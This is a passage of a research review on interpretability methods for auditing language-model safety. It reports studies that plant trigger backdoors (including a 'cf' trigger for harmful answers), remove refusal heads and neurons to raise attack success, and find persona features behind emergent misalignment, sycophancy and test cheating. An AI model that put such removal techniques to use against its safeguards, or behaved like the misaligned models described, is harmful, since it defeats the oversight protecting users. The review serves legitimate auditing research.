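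Liu and colleagues reported that removing a single attention head from Llama-2, which altered 0.006% of the parameters, raised the attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64.

Chen and colleagues searched for safety neurons by giving the same harmful instructions to a safety-trained model and to its counterpart without safety training, then ranking neurons by how much their activations differed. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues ranked neurons by how much more often they fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. A neuron that fires on 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones would score 0.8. Neither ranking shows that a neuron causes refusal, since a neuron that only responds to drug names could also score highly.

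Liu and colleagues found 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B that mostly control the wording of refusals. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the refusal gap by only 0.2%, so the chosen neurons matter. Removing the chosen neurons changed 57% of the replies from a stock refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. The model still gave these warnings after 500 neurons were removed. The researchers think that safety training added a thin layer of stock refusals over a more robust tendency to warn about harm, which the model had learned in pretraining.

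Some of their counts are hard to reconcile. In a smaller test, they report that removing the 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance, but in the larger one they found only three harmful answers among 520 requests. The smaller test used replies of only 60 tokens, so they may have counted a reply that opened with a warning as compliance.

The relevant neurons also vary with the kind of harm. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with prompts about suicide, only 66% of the neurons matched the general list. Removing the general neurons even made the model firmer, moving 7 of 17 suicide prompts from an unclear answer to a refusal. An auditor who tested only one kind of harm could therefore misjudge how strongly a component affects another kind, and whether it makes the output more or less safe.

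### Whether refusal has one mechanism

Work in 2025 complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Each family forms a cone, so mixtures of its basic directions also control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

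Recognising harm and refusing seem to be separate steps, so evidence that a model recognises harmful requests does not establish that it will refuse them. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) assigns recognition mainly to attention and refusal mainly to the MLPs, and finds that safety training mostly strengthens refusal. In six Qwen reasoning models, information about harm was present throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs wrote most of the refusal signal at the start of the answer. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which uses such components to repair models, also separates the two steps but finds attention heads that contribute to each. The two studies agree more on the steps than on which components carry them out.

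In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared reasons for refusing, using 11 sets of prompts that included hate speech, requests for help with crimes, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot perform. In each of three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, they calculated a direction for each set from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

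Adding any of these directions had much the same effect. At the strength reported for Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones with every direction. The refusals differed mainly in wording. For example, the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced moral judgements or statements that the model is not human.

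Removing the directions revealed larger differences. In Gemma, removing the direction for crime eliminated 14.1% of the refusals in a mixed test set, and none of the other ten eliminated more than 4%. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets eliminated 81.1% in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a core but also have distinct parts. Results from a sparse autoencoder supported this conclusion, with a few features common to all the sets and many that appeared in only one or two.

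These figures support the 2024 finding more than the paper's title suggests, because one well-chosen direction still accounts for most refusals. But whether an auditor finds that direction depends on the prompts they use. An auditor who used only prompts about crime would have left 86% of Gemma's refusals intact and might have concluded that refusal does not depend on a single direction.

Refusal may also begin before safety training. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B after pretraining alone, and they refused 48%, 35% and 16% of a set of harmful queries. By training a mask over the MLP neurons, the researchers found a circuit in each model with less than 1% of the model's parameters. The models refused every query when all MLP neurons outside the circuit were switched off, and none when only the circuit was switched off. On HarmBench,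 another set of harmful requests, removing the circuits raised attack success rates from 33–48% to 88–91%, far more than random removals of the same size did.

The perfect refusal rate is a reason for caution, because a circuit that explained Mistral's behaviour should refuse about as often as Mistral does, which is 16% of the time. The researchers trained the mask on examples of refusals, with no term for harmless requests, so the training did not penalise a circuit that refuses everything. It also rewarded the rest of the model for complying with harmful requests. With so many neurons to choose from, such training may create a behaviour as well as locate one. The comparison with random removals cannot rule this out, because those removals were not optimised to produce compliance. Separate searches of the same model also returned circuits with an average overlap of only 0.26.

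### SafeSeek's backdoor and alignment circuits

The best-known figures for a component that produces unwanted output come from SafeSeek. Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning the models on 1,000 examples, 10% of which contained a trigger. A nonsense phrase made the models give a stock refusal to any request, the letters "cf" made them give harmful answers, and a poetic style made them assign the wrong topic to news articles.

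Of the two masks in the search, the clean mask leaves a network that behaves normally and the backdoor mask leaves a circuit that carries out the attack. That circuit must also differ from the model's normal output when the trigger is absent. A further term sets a cost for each unit. If c and b are 1 when the unit is on in the clean and backdoor masks, and 0 when it is off, the cost is

1.0 × c × b + 0.5 × (1 − c) + 5.0 × b

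The penalty for a unit is 0 if it is on only in the clean mask, 0.5 if it is off in both masks, 5.5 if it is on only in the backdoor mask, and 6.0 if it is on in both. Training therefore adds a backdoor-only unit only if it helps a lot. The pressure to keep the two networks apart is weak because the penalty for sharing a unit is only slightly higher than for reserving it for the backdoor.

The researchers trained the masks on 100 examples, then removed the units that the clean mask had switched off. The table shows how often each backdoor worked before and after the removal, both on the kind of data used to plant it and on a different dataset.

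| Backdoor | Model | Units removed | Attack success, same data | Attack success, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal after a phrase | Llama | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| Stock refusal after a phrase | Qwen | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Harmful answers after "cf" | Llama | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| Harmful answers after "cf" | Qwen | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
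| Wrong topic for poetic style | Llama | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |
| Wrong topic for poetic style | Qwen | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% |

The removals did little damage. With the first backdoor removed, Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. The usually quoted fall in how often a backdoor worked, from 100% to 0.4%, is the best result on new data, and it involves a very narrow behaviour in which a fixed phrase produces a fixed reply. The backdoor triggered by poetic style still worked 30.1% of the time in Llama.

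Yu and colleagues also ran the backdoor circuit for the nonsense phrase on its own. It gave the attacker's output on every input with the trigger and on almost none without it. In Llama, this circuit contains 1.7% of the units, about four times as many as the researchers removed. Nearly all of the circuit is shared with the clean network, and the shared units make up 1.70% of the total. Yu and colleagues take this small number as evidence that the backdoor is separate from normal behaviour, but the overlap could not have been larger than the circuit itself. The units that can run the backdoor alone are therefore almost entirely different from the units whose removal stops it, so the term "the backdoor circuit" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which set it refers to.

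A low attack success rate is not enough on its own, because it can also mean that the whole model has stopped working. This happened in another experiment, where the researchers trained the masks without forcing each switch to be fully on or off. Attack success also fell to 0%, but so did the score on GSM8K.

For refusal, the researchers searched for heads and neurons together. Removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons from Llama raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, attack success rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%, so the removal harmed its other abilities more than it had with the backdoors. When the researchers searched only for heads, they had to remove 8.89% of them to reach 60.2% attack success, whereas removing 0.32% of the neurons raised it to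 96.1%. This search has the same weakness as the search in pretrained models, because it also favoured a remaining network that does not refuse.

Yu and colleagues also used the circuits in fine-tuning. Updating only the backdoor circuit on clean data reduced attack success to 0% in both models, and left 98.0% of Llama's parameters and 94.2% of Qwen's unchanged. Conventional fine-tuning also reached 0%, with slightly better scores in mathematics, so the advantage of updating only the circuit is that less of the model changes. The alignment circuit was more useful. When the researchers trained Llama to be more helpful but excluded this circuit from the updates, the share of harmful requests that it handled safely fell only from 94.5% to 93.8%, compared with a fall to 89.8% under conventional fine-tuning.

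### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied why some of these models comply with harmful requests. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of refusal from an activation, and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In the less safe models, the probability rose and levelled off at about the same value as in safer ones, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning.

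These closing tokens are almost identical for every prompt, so the drop probably depends on information that attention heads bring from earlier in the text. To find the heads responsible, the researchers gave the probe each head's contribution separately. A few heads strongly lowered the estimate. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10% on JailbreakBench and on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised harmful requests. Before any intervention, attack success for two DeepSeek-based models in the study was between 19% and 38%.

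These heads contribute to harmful output by weakening a restraint. The 2024 score for safety heads would have missed them because it assigns 0 to any head whose removal makes refusal more likely.

The drop may have another explanation. The researchers trained the probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harmful content instead of an approaching refusal. The high estimates during the reasoning would then show that the model had recognised the harm, not that it was about to refuse. The fall in attack success is stronger evidence because it does not depend on what the probe measures. However, Yin and colleagues warn that switching off heads may damage other abilities and that self-repair may limit its effect. They switched off no more than 3% of heads when generating answers, because removing more can make the text collapse.

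### Features behind broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow fault can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o to give bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. They then added each of these to the model's activations, a technique known as steering, and found ten that produced misalignment.

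The strongest feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that models learn to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

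The feature also became more active before misalignment appeared. Its activity rose when 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat at coding problems, even though that model scored 0% on the misalignment test. However, the researchers knew to watch this feature because they had already studied openly misaligned models.

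Fine-tuning also weakens features that hold back misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature that is most active at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model. Subtracting protective features from the original model often had little effect, so their absence alone may not cause misalignment.

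Comparing a faulty model's activations with a normal model's requires a version of the model from before the fault appeared. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, chose features using only the faulty model. They collected good and bad answers to the same prompts and used gradients to estimate how much each feature's departure from its usual activation contributed to each answer. They then subtracted the contribution to the good answer from the contribution to the bad one. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active and favours the bad answer. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model with emergent misalignment and 148 from one that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, the 100 highest-scoring features included more that could change the behaviour than the 100 whose activations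 differed most between the faulty model and a normal one.

The same feature, associated with angry political argument, ranked first for both misalignment and undesirable endorsement. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. The two faults may have a common cause, but the steering result alone does not show that this feature originally caused either one. A feature that makes everything the model writes more extreme could worsen its results on many different tests.

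Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that four openly available models have features similar to those in OpenAI's models. Steering with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

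### A search that found no stable site

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a reasoning model's deference to authority. They asked DeepSeek-14B each of 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a claim that an expert, such as a Stanford professor, favoured a particular wrong answer. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without the claim but switched to the expert's answer with it.

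The researchers ran seven patching tests to find where in the network the expert's claim took effect. They copied activations from the run without the claim into the run with it, and measured what share of the original margin between the right and wrong answers this restored. They repeated this on questions where the claim had not changed the answer, for comparison. Patching a site that carries the expert's influence should restore more of the margin on questions where the claim had changed the answer.

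Only one test found sites where patching restored more in the changed cases than in the controls. It scanned six layers and the last 24 token positions, using 33 changed answers and 33 controls. But the researchers had selected those sites because they showed a difference in this sample. When they patched the selected sites together, and when they tested sites on questions not used in the selection, patching restored more in the controls. Without these follow-up tests, they might have reported a mechanism that did not exist.

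A mechanism may still exist despite the negative results. On control questions where the expert's claim barely moved the margin, the small gap inflates the share restored. Li and colleagues also capped each share at 1, which hides differences among the largest effects. They suggest that deference may be spread across the network and vary with context, or that their methods may be too weak to locate it. Alternatively, the influence may be spread through the model's written reasoning, most of which lies outside the last 24 positions.

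### What the successful searches have in common

In most of the successful searches, researchers or developers had trained the behaviour into the model as a fairly narrow habit. Yu and colleagues planted each backdoor with about 100 triggered examples, and Wang and colleagues produced misalignment with datasets that each repeated one kind of fault. Developers also train chat models to refuse, often in stock phrases. Such training may change a few components greatly, which would make them easier to find than those behind a tendency the model learned gradually from varied text.

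Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively straightforward. They knew what the behaviour was, had prompts that elicited it, and could detect it automatically. They could also compare the model before and after a brief period of training in which this fault was probably one of the largest changes. Li and colleagues also knew in advance about their model's deference to the expert and could easily elicit and detect it, so those advantages cannot explain why one search succeeded and the other failed. But they had no earlier version of the model without the fault, and no single episode of training that had introduced it.

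Liu and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They applied one method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. Removing the neurons it identified reduced the measured gap by 64% for refusal and 80% for sycophancy, and they attribute both behaviours to later training that opposed a habit from pretraining. Removal had no effect on the other six, which included factual recall, mathematics and choice of language. However, sycophancy closely resembles deference to an expert. Liu and colleagues measured a single "yes" or "no" at the start of the reply, whereas DeepSeek-14B reasoned at length before choosing an answer, so the length of the computation may matter as well as the origin of the behaviour. The refusal circuits in pretrained models are also hard to reconcile with the explanation, unless the mask training helped to create them.

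Success at finding planted backdoors is therefore a poor guide to how often the same methods would find harmful tendencies that nobody intended. Published results may also overstate how well these methods work, since researchers have less reason to write up a search that finds nothing. A fairer test would search for the same fault, such as deference to experts, both in a model that already has it and in one where researchers have planted it. None of these studies made that comparison.

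## Testing whether the components cause the behaviour

Before claiming that a circuit causes a behaviour, an auditor has to intervene on the whole circuit and compare the effect with the effects of other interventions.

### Five tests

Suppose a model normally refuses 95% of harmful requests, and an auditor has found 12 attention heads that seem to cause the refusals. The auditor can check this claim with five tests, each of which rules out a different mistake.

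| Test | What the auditor does | Mistake it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removes the 12 heads from the full model | The heads are active during refusals but contribute nothing |
| Sufficiency | Disables or holds fixed everything except the 12 heads | The heads are only a fragment of the mechanism |
| Minimality | Removes each head from the circuit in turn | Some of the heads are passengers |
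| Specificity | Measures unrelated abilities after removing the heads | The heads do general work that every task needs |
| Random comparison | Removes other sets of 12 heads | Any removal of this size would have the same effect |

If removing the 12 chosen heads lowers the refusal rate to 20%, but removing 12 random heads leaves it at 93%, the chosen heads matter for refusal. If removing the random heads also lowers the rate, to 25%, the auditor has learned only that the model is fragile. Heads that matter for refusal may also do much else, and a large drop in the model's general knowledge after their removal would show this.

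A circuit can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it. For example, a circuit that contains only the last step of a refusal depends on earlier heads to recognise the harm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls the patching test for necessity "noising" and the one for sufficiency "denoising".

### Formal hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned some of these requirements into statistical tests. They define a circuit by its connections, and their three strictest tests describe an ideal one:

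- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added, which presumably does nothing.

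Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two were synthetic circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model, and both passed every test. The other four came from trained transformers. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year passed none. These four circuits were still far better than random parts of the network, though two of them could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

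Passing these tests can be weak evidence that a circuit is ideal, because each test starts from that assumption and rejects it only if the data contradict it. A small test set therefore makes passing easier. A circuit that beats the full model on 7 of 10 inputs passes, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, but a circuit that beats it on 700 of 1,000 fails. An auditor who wanted a circuit to pass could test it on only a few inputs.

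A safety claim needs evidence that the circuit is sufficient, not just a lack of evidence that it isn't. Shi and colleagues also offer a more flexible test of sufficiency that requires such evidence. The data must show that the circuit reproduces the model better than, say, 90% of random circuits. This standard is easy to meet, however, because a few randomly chosen connections will seldom do anything useful.

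### Making the comparison fair

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) uses GPT-2 small and a simple copying task to show how easily a removal experiment can go wrong. The model reads text such as "apple chair river stone. apple chair river" and should continue with "stone".

The first problem was a bug in an existing program for removing an attention head. An attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads before adding them to the residual stream. The program set part of the output to zero after this mixing, so it removed part of many heads' outputs instead of one head's entire output. Huang compared its results with those of a corrected version. Across the 144 heads, the correlation was only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The faulty program still returned a ranking, so nothing in its results would have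 alerted an auditor to the error.

With the corrected code, Huang chose the top five heads using half the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads cut the probability of the correct word by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for random heads and about 5% for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets did as much damage as the chosen five. The comparison within layers matters because four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where removing almost any head might disrupt later processing.

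The evidence that these heads are specific to copying was weaker. Removing them also lowered the log probability of correct answers to arithmetic questions, by about two thirds as much as for copying. This difference between the tasks could be due to chance, since about 8% of random sets of heads showed one at least as large, and 27% did in a bigger rerun. The heads do affect copying, but these results don't justify calling them "copying heads". In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test.

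An auditor who measured only accuracy would have missed this failure and reported no side effects, because GPT-2 small answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly to begin with and its accuracy could not fall. To check whether removing a harmful circuit damages other abilities, the auditor needs tasks the model can do, and preferably a graded measure such as probability or the logit gap.

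Random sets also have to match the circuit on the right properties. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested sets of 100 heads in a model that processes both images and text. It compared them with random sets matched by layer, and with others matched by both layer and how much the heads attended to the image. One chosen set beat all 20 random sets matched on both, but not all 20 matched on layer alone. The number of random sets also limits the conclusion. A circuit no better than a random set would still beat all 20 about 5% of the time, compared with 0.4% for 250 sets.

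### What to put in a component's place

Researchers can replace a component's activation with zero or with its average over a set of reference prompts. They also often replace it with the activation from a different prompt, which they call resampling. The three choices can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They studied how models judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in a single fact. For a given neuron, they take the midpoint between its activations on the true and the false statement, and measure any intervention as

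dose = (new activation − midpoint) / (usual activation − midpoint)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0, the neuron carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at −1 it has the activation for the opposite statement.

If a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero while the model reads the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 2) / (3 − 2) = −2. The experimenter meant to remove the neuron's evidence but instead supplied evidence for "false" at twice its natural strength. With activations of 10 and 8, the dose would be −9. Substituting the average of the pair gives a dose of 0, as intended. Resampling gives 1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement activation came from the true or the false statement.

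Setting a component's output to zero can also break a model in ways unrelated to the behaviour, because later layers may depend on the component's usual output. If a head adds the same large number on every prompt, setting it to zero may disrupt everything the model does, including refusals, and the auditor may mistake the head for a safety mechanism. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason for using the component's average output instead. In its experiments, circuits needed more components to perform well when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero than when they used averages.

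Replacing a component's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts can also hide the component's effect. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that averaging and resampling delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. Suppose a head has an activation of 2 on every harmful request and 0 on every harmless one. If all the reference prompts are harmful, the average is 2, so substituting it on a harmful request leaves the head's signal intact, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the head is unnecessary. If the reference prompts are harmless, the average is 0, and substituting it removes the signal.

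No replacement value is best for every network. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their average, perhaps because many units in such networks are usually at or near zero, which makes the average the unusual value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tests a constant chosen to harm the model as little as possible, so that any remaining damage is less likely to come from an odd choice of value. An auditor without time to find such a constant can at least run the test with both zero and an average, and be suspicious of a component that matters under only one of them.

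### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

Li and Subramani ran the most thorough test of specificity so far. They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy school science questions, and hard school science questions. They used five models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. They tested each circuit on 200 examples that they had not used to build it.

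The researchers first asked whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task. An example's circuit is its top-scoring 10% of components, and the task's circuit is the set of components that recur in at least half of the examples. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 70 components and 62 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse is 62/70, or 88.6%.

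To measure necessity, they compared the task's circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mixture of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Suppose a model scores 80% normally, 70% without the random set and 30% without the circuit. Necessity is the difference between the last two scores divided by the normal score, which is 40/80, or 0.5. The random set must have the same mixture of attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, because MLP blocks are far more common in these circuits than in the model as a whole. In one Llama model they are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, so a set drawn without matching the mixture would consist almost entirely of heads.

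The specificity test removed each task's circuit in turn and measured how much accuracy fell on all six tasks. The specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average fall when another task's circuit is removed. A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit reduces its accuracy no more than removing another task's circuit does, on average.

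| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and blocks recur across examples but are hardly specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons are task-specific but barely recur. The contrast held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. With EAP-IG, the gap was 1.6 points for heads and blocks and 36.1 points for neurons.

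The circuits' specificity is low partly because they are so large. For addition in Llama 3.2 3B, the top 10% included all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and removing those would probably ruin performance on any task. That circuit also leaves no MLP blocks for a matched random set, so its necessity score is difficult to interpret. Circuits for other tasks included fewer blocks, but usually more than half. The result is good evidence against treating circuits of this size as separate mechanisms, but weaker evidence about small, carefully chosen sets of heads.

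The researchers also tested whether these large circuits contained task-specific parts by removing only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. This worked for addition, where the removal cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, removing the supposedly exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as their own task, or more. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the start of the text, which suggests it has a general role.

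An auditor who wants to remove an "unsafe" circuit faces a different problem with each kind of unit. Removing a circuit of heads and blocks may well stop the harmful behaviour by damaging the whole model. Removing a circuit of neurons is more targeted, but the auditor builds that circuit from a sample of harmful requests. Only about 4% of the neurons that score highly on any one request recur across the sample, so another request may depend on neurons outside the circuit. Removing the recurring neurons did cut accuracy substantially on most tasks, but partial success is less useful in safety than in arithmetic, because an attacker can keep trying until a request gets through.

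Removing a circuit that is specific to one task can still harm performance on other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing another task's neuron circuit made the model lose an average of between 26% and 31% of its accuracy on addition, the colour questions and both sets of science questions, compared with between 55% and 100% when the task's own circuit was removed.

The most instructive failure was on indirect object identification (IOI), where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while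 the features that pick out the right name change from example to example. A circuit built from harmful requests in a standard format could likewise capture the format instead of the harmful content.

None of the six tasks concerns safety or requires a long answer, and all five models are small. Li and Subramani also say that their results apply less directly to edits to a single direction, such as the refusal direction. That seems right, because such an edit leaves the rest of each head's and block's output in place.

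### When either of two components is enough

All of these tests can mislead when a model has a backup component that can do the same job. Suppose that heads A and B can each signal that a request is harmful, and that a later layer produces a refusal if it receives at least one signal.

| Heads working | Refusal margin | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4.0 | Refuses |
| A only | 4.0 | Refuses |
| B only | 4.0 | Refuses |
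| Neither | −1.0 | Complies |

Removing either head A or head B alone changes nothing, but removing both ends the refusals. An auditor who removes heads only one at a time will therefore report that neither is necessary.

A step-by-step search does slightly better. It removes A first and leaves it out because nothing changes. With A gone, removing B lowers the margin by 5.0, so the search keeps B. A search that began with B would have kept A instead, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports this failure in a toy model, where ACDC recovered only one of two interchangeable heads. If A and B carried a backdoor, an auditor who found and deleted only B would leave the backdoor working.

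Patching in the other direction finds both heads. The auditor starts from a prompt on which neither head signals harm and copies in A's activation from a harmful request, which raises the margin to 4.0. Copying in only B's activation has the same effect. But Heimersheim and Nanda show that this direction fails when two components have to work together, because adding either one alone does nothing. In that case, removing either one breaks the behaviour, so removal finds both. An auditor who doesn't know how the components combine needs to patch in both directions.

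In trained models, the effect of removing a component is also harder to interpret because the remaining components can change what they do in response. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also compensated, though imperfectly, for the removal of many individual attention heads in later layers.

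The clearest measurements concern the backup heads in the IOI circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers, and the margin between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution to the correct answer, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs to stop them compensating, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

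To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove the known components first and then measure how much more each remaining component matters:

growth = (effect of removing B once A is gone) − (effect of removing B while A is present)

In the two-head example this is 5.0 − 0 = 5.0, while an irrelevant head would score 0 − 0 = 0. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can score the same as an irrelevant component on any measure that examines components one at a time in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, their method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Their method's figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing, when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. So the method was detecting backups for the heads removed in the original test, not just a general reaction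 to damage.

The method has been less successful beyond this circuit. In eight other models, the heads it selected completed a circuit for repeating text better than random heads did. They outperformed the next most relevant heads of the same kind, a tougher comparison, in only five of those models. The method also needs a set of components to remove first. In the two-head example, an auditor who had tested only single removals would have no reason to start with A.

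Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. In four models of seven to nine billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the true-or-false judgement. They then reduced the dose to these neurons gradually and watched 81 later units. If the later units were emergency backups, they should stay at rest until the loss reached some threshold. Instead, the contribution of 68 units changed roughly in a straight line with the dose:

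contribution = baseline + slope × dose

The slope was negative for 52 of the 68 units, so they contributed more as the main neurons contributed less. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. With a baseline of 1 and a slope of −3, a counterweight contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the main neurons carry no information, and 4 when they carry the opposite information. The unit responds to the main neurons in the same way in all three cases, although the increase can look like a new response that compensates for their loss. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

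The straight lines also predicted the results at doses the researchers had not used to fit them, which is good evidence against a sudden switch in this task. But the researchers tested only one task, with a one-word answer, and chose the later units because those units promote or suppress words related to truth, so they have not shown that all self-repair works this way. Under either explanation, an auditor cannot conclude from a small effect of removing one component that the component is unimportant.

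### Whether safety depends on a few components

How many components an auditor must remove together depends on how widely the model spreads the behaviour. For refusal, the findings conflict.

Some studies find that the ability to refuse harmful requests is concentrated in a few attention heads. Yu and colleagues report that the 2024 search for safety heads located this ability in a sparse subset of heads. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed about 50 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3, and the model then answered harmful requests it had previously refused. Mostly the same heads ranked highly across different harmful prompts.

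Other papers find that refusal is spread out across the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single head or attention layer that was necessary for refusal in a small Qwen model, and removing larger parts of the model garbled the answers to harmless prompts too. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) could not remove refusal from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with any single direction it tried. One direction reversed 4% of refusals while the text stayed coherent, and another stopped 88% of them, but only by making the model incoherent.

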